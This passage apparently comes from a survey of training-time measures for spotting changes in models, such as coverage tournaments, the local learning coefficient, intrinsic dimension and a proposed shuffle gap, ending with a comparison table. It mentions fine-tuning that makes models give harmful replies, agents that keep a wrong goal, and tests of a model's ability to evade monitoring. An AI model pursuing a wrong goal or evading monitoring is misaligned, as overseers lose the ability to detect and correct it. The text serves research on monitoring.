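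Chen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between checkpoints with a tournament. In each pairing, a checkpoint fails on a held-out response if its rival gives that response at least N times as much probability. Suppose N = 4 for the two models in the table. On graphs that follow the rare rule, the first model gives the right route five times as much probability as the second, so the second fails on these graphs, which make up 10% of examples. On the other graphs, the second gives the right route only 1.8 times as much probability as the first, so the first never fails. With more checkpoints, each one's score is its highest failure rate against any rival, and the lowest score wins. In the graph experiment, checkpoints chosen this way succeeded within N attempts more often than those with the lowest KL.

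The tournament takes little extra computation because the software already computes these probabilities to measure the loss. But if every checkpoint has lost an ability, comparing them won't reveal the problem. The method also compares whole responses, so a model that solves a problem correctly in different words can still fail.

Coverage has a more serious weakness as a safety measure, because it counts only responses that a model gives too little probability, not those it gives too much. Suppose fine-tuning makes 20% of a model's replies harmful and leaves the rest in their original proportions. The probability of each original reply falls by a fifth, so p/q is only 1.25 and coverage failure is zero at N = 2. A developer could reverse the comparison by sampling replies from the fine-tuned model and counting those that the original was at least N times less likely to write. This might catch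 the harmful replies, but it would also pick up harmless changes of style. Chen and colleagues tested coverage only on graphs, not on harmful behavior.

### The local learning coefficient

Coverage depends only on a model's predictions, so it can't distinguish networks that make the same predictions in different ways, as Liu and colleagues' networks did. The local learning coefficient can distinguish them because it measures how freely the parameters can change without raising the loss. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

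Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The coefficient, λ, describes how fast this volume shrinks as the limit gets tighter:

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches zero

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss rises as w² from the minimum. Halving ε shrinks the allowed range of w to 71% of its length, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the range shrinks only to 84%, so λ is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A lower coefficient means a less tightly constrained, and in this sense simpler, solution. The flatness measure that Liu and colleagues used can't distinguish the w⁴ case from a parameter with no effect, because it relies on second derivatives, which are zero at the minimum in both cases.

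Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) estimates it by taking a random walk from a checkpoint through nearby parameter settings and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient while training a 3-million-parameter language model. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient briefly leveled off, then looked for changes in the model. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common longer phrases, and by step 17,000 it had formed induction heads. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

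They also trained a tiny Transformer to predict numbers from examples in its context. Late in training, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This decline did not show in the average error on typical inputs, but the coefficient, which had been rising, began to fall.

A developer would want to detect that kind of change, but the coefficient showed only that something had changed, and the researchers had to work out what. They expect only large-scale changes to show up clearly, and they didn't establish that changes in the coefficient cause changes in behavior or the reverse.

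### A mouse that learns to find the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, compared the coefficient with what an agent pursues. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a grid with 121 open squares. In 40% of episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random place. The mouse usually went through three phases:

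| Phase | Policy | Mean coefficient over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

A developer who stopped training in the second phase would have a competent agent with the wrong goal, much like the CoinRun agent. The coefficient rose sharply at each switch, but the agent's regret, the gap between its average reward and the best possible, fell sharply at the same times, so the developer could have detected the changes from the reward alone. The coefficient also drifted down in the third phase while the policy stayed essentially the same. It can therefore change while the goal stays the same, and its value doesn't identify the goal.

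The theory is more informative about why a wrong goal might last. Elliott and colleagues prove results about an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. After n episodes, it prefers a simpler policy to a better one if

difference in λ > (n / ln n) × difference in regret

The coefficients above differ by 203 between the last two phases. If heading for the corner lowers reward by an average of 0.05, the learner keeps doing it for about 43,000 episodes. If it lowers reward by 0.01, the learner continues for about 250,000. A wrong goal that rarely lowers reward could therefore survive a great deal of training. But nobody has worked out exactly how this learner relates to ordinary training, and the experiment didn't test these numbers.

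### Susceptibilities

Susceptibility is a finer measure that connects parts of a network with particular tokens. Researchers vary the parameters of one part, such as an attention head, and compare the change in overall loss with the change in loss on each token to find the tokens that depend unusually heavily on that head. In *Structural Inference* (2025), the strongest pattern in a small model concerned where words begin and end, and another corresponded to the induction heads and the heads that support them.

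In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used these results to control what a model learned. When they left the tokens most closely linked to induction heads out of the training loss, almost no induction heads formed. When they counted those tokens two or four times in the loss, the heads formed sooner.

Their second experiment is more relevant to goals. They trained Transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. The researchers then tested the models on strings like "))((" to find out which rule each had learned, and average accuracy was 31%.

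In theory, when two solutions have the same loss, training favors the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, then trained 100 new models on each altered dataset. Adding strings that were almost nested made every model learn to count, and average accuracy on the test strings fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of brackets raised average accuracy to 49.7%. Both rules gave the same answers on all the added strings.

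So the geometry of the loss can contain information about how models will generalise that the loss itself doesn't. But the theory was only partly right. The researchers intended the second set of strings to raise the coefficient for counting, but it lowered the coefficient for both solutions, and more for nesting. They also chose the strings by studying 30 models whose accuracy on the test strings they already knew. A developer who hadn't thought of the counting rule wouldn't have had those test strings.

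The sampling is practical for small models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used four random walks of 100 samples each, with batches of 16 texts, on a model that had trained for 50,000 steps. Researchers are beginning to apply these ideas to much larger models, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

### Intrinsic dimension

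Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of parameters that training must adjust for a model to reach a given score on a task. Prasad and colleagues measured it for the 14 versions of the mathematics training set described earlier. For each version, they fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B with 30 LoRA adapters of different sizes and found the smallest adapter that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems.

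Training sets with lower intrinsic dimension generally produced more accurate models. The rank correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.82 for perplexity. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.63. With only 14 training sets, these gaps could be partly due to chance, although the intrinsic-dimension correlations barely changed when the researchers used other accuracy thresholds.

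The measure also detected the irrelevant steps that perplexity had handled badly. Short explanations needed 3.9 million adjustable parameters, while the same explanations with two irrelevant steps needed 533 million. The measure still ranked explanations with eight irrelevant steps as slightly easier to learn than those with four, though training on the eight-step version produced a much less accurate model. When half the short explanations led to wrong answers, they needed 2.7 billion parameters.

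Part of this success may come from how Prasad and colleagues define the measure. They find intrinsic dimension by checking how accurate models become on the training problems, so it already includes some information about how well each training set works. Measuring it takes 20 to 30 fine-tuning runs per training set, which they acknowledge is a lot of computation. They used it to compare training sets for one model, not to follow a model through training.

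A developer could adapt Prasad and colleagues' measure for safety by finding the smallest adapter that makes each checkpoint misbehave. Turner and colleagues misaligned a model with a very small adapter, which suggests that the required size can be small. Prasad and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks, so whether the measure would predict misconduct is unknown.

### The shuffle gap as a training monitor

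Developers could also adapt the earlier shuffling experiments to monitor training. At each checkpoint, they could score the same tokens twice, once with the distant text intact and once with it shuffled. The difference in loss, or shuffle gap, would estimate how much the model uses the order of that text. A third score, with the distant text replaced by text from another document, would separate the value of the order from that of the content.

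Suppose the loss is 2.00 with intact text, 2.01 with chunks of the same document shuffled, and 2.05 with chunks from other documents. Order then reduces the loss by 0.01 nats per token, and content reduces it by another 0.04. If the reduction from order rose to 0.03 later in training while the reduction from content stayed the same, the model would probably have learned to use more of the document's structure.

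This would need only two extra passes over a test set. The developer could average the gap over selected tokens, such as names that reappear, so that other tokens don't dilute it.

The shuffle gap appears to be untested as a training monitor. None of the shuffling studies described earlier measured it in one model throughout training. The closest measure is the in-context learning score, which Olsson and colleagues tracked through training, but it compares loss on early and late tokens and doesn't isolate the effect of order.

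One possible measure of long-range structure is how much a model's loss rises when distant text is scrambled. This gap would also grow if the model merely got worse at reading scrambled text. A developer could inflate it this way on purpose, so an auditor would need to see the individual losses as well as the gap. The gap could also stay the same while a model's goals changed, since keeping a goal may not depend on the order of distant text.

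### How the measures compare

Most of the measures that researchers have checked against misconduct require someone to name the misconduct first. For example, order parameters track a property the researcher has chosen, such as alignment, and Kaplan's proposed measures include tests of a model's ability to evade monitoring. Measures such as POLCA and the local learning coefficient can reveal a change nobody has named, but little or no evidence links them to misconduct. Fine-tuning loss is a partial exception, because Zhang and colleagues found that it tracked misalignment, but only on data they already knew to be harmful.

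| Measure | What it detects | Cost | Known failures | Checked against safety-relevant behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Changes spread over many tokens | Almost none | Dilution; missing contexts; the model's own mistakes | Not directly |
| Fine-tuning loss | How well a model has fitted the task | Almost none | Falls on good and bad data alike | Yes; tracked misalignment on harmful data |
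| Percentiles of the loss | A few very badly predicted tokens | Almost none | Can't separate decisions from choices of wording | No |
| Loss on repeated sequences | Recall from earlier text | Almost none | Omits other uses of context | No |
| LongPPL | Use of distant text | Extra passes through a strong model | Omits tokens that model can't predict | No |
| In-context learning score | Overall benefit from context | Almost none | Can stay flat while learning continues | No |
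| Token learning times | When each token becomes predictable | Token losses at many checkpoints | Available only after much of the drop | No |
| POLCA | Separate skills behind one token's loss | High | Tried only on tiny models | No |
| Flatness (Hessian trace) | Differences between networks with equal loss | Moderate | Can't distinguish some kinds of flatness | No |
| Coverage tournament | Loss of rare abilities | Low | Can't detect new misconduct or abilities every checkpoint lacks | No |
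| Local learning coefficient | Large changes in how a network works | Hundreds of sampling steps per checkpoint | Doesn't identify the change; can drift while behavior stays the same | Only in a small grid world |
| Susceptibilities | Links between network parts and tokens | Similar sampling for each part | Needs interpretation; one intervention worked for the wrong reason | No; only on which bracket rule a model learned |
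| Intrinsic dimension | How easily a model learns from a dataset | 20 to 30 fine-tuning runs per dataset | Doesn't track a model through training | No |
| Shuffle gap | Use of the order of distant text | Two extra passes | Grows if a model gets worse at scrambled text | No; untested as a monitor |
| Turns in an adapter's direction | Sudden changes during fine-tuning | Low | Turns may not match changes in conduct | Yes, with conflicting results |
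| "Toxic persona" feature | Internal signs of misalignment | Low once researchers find the feature | May not cover other kinds of misconduct | Yes; sometimes gave early warning |
| Loss on harmful replies | Greater readiness to write them | One pass over prepared replies | Omits harms outside the set | Yes, in finished models |
| Order parameters | Changes in a named property of answers | Sampling and grading at each checkpoint | Omits properties nobody has named | Yes |
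| Kaplan's proposed measures | Capability, evasion of monitoring and faster AI research | High | Tests can miss unexpected capabilities | Partly; evading monitoring is itself a safety concern |
| Direct tests of conduct | Behavior in chosen situations | High, especially for long tasks | Noise; situations nobody tested | Yes; they measure it directly |
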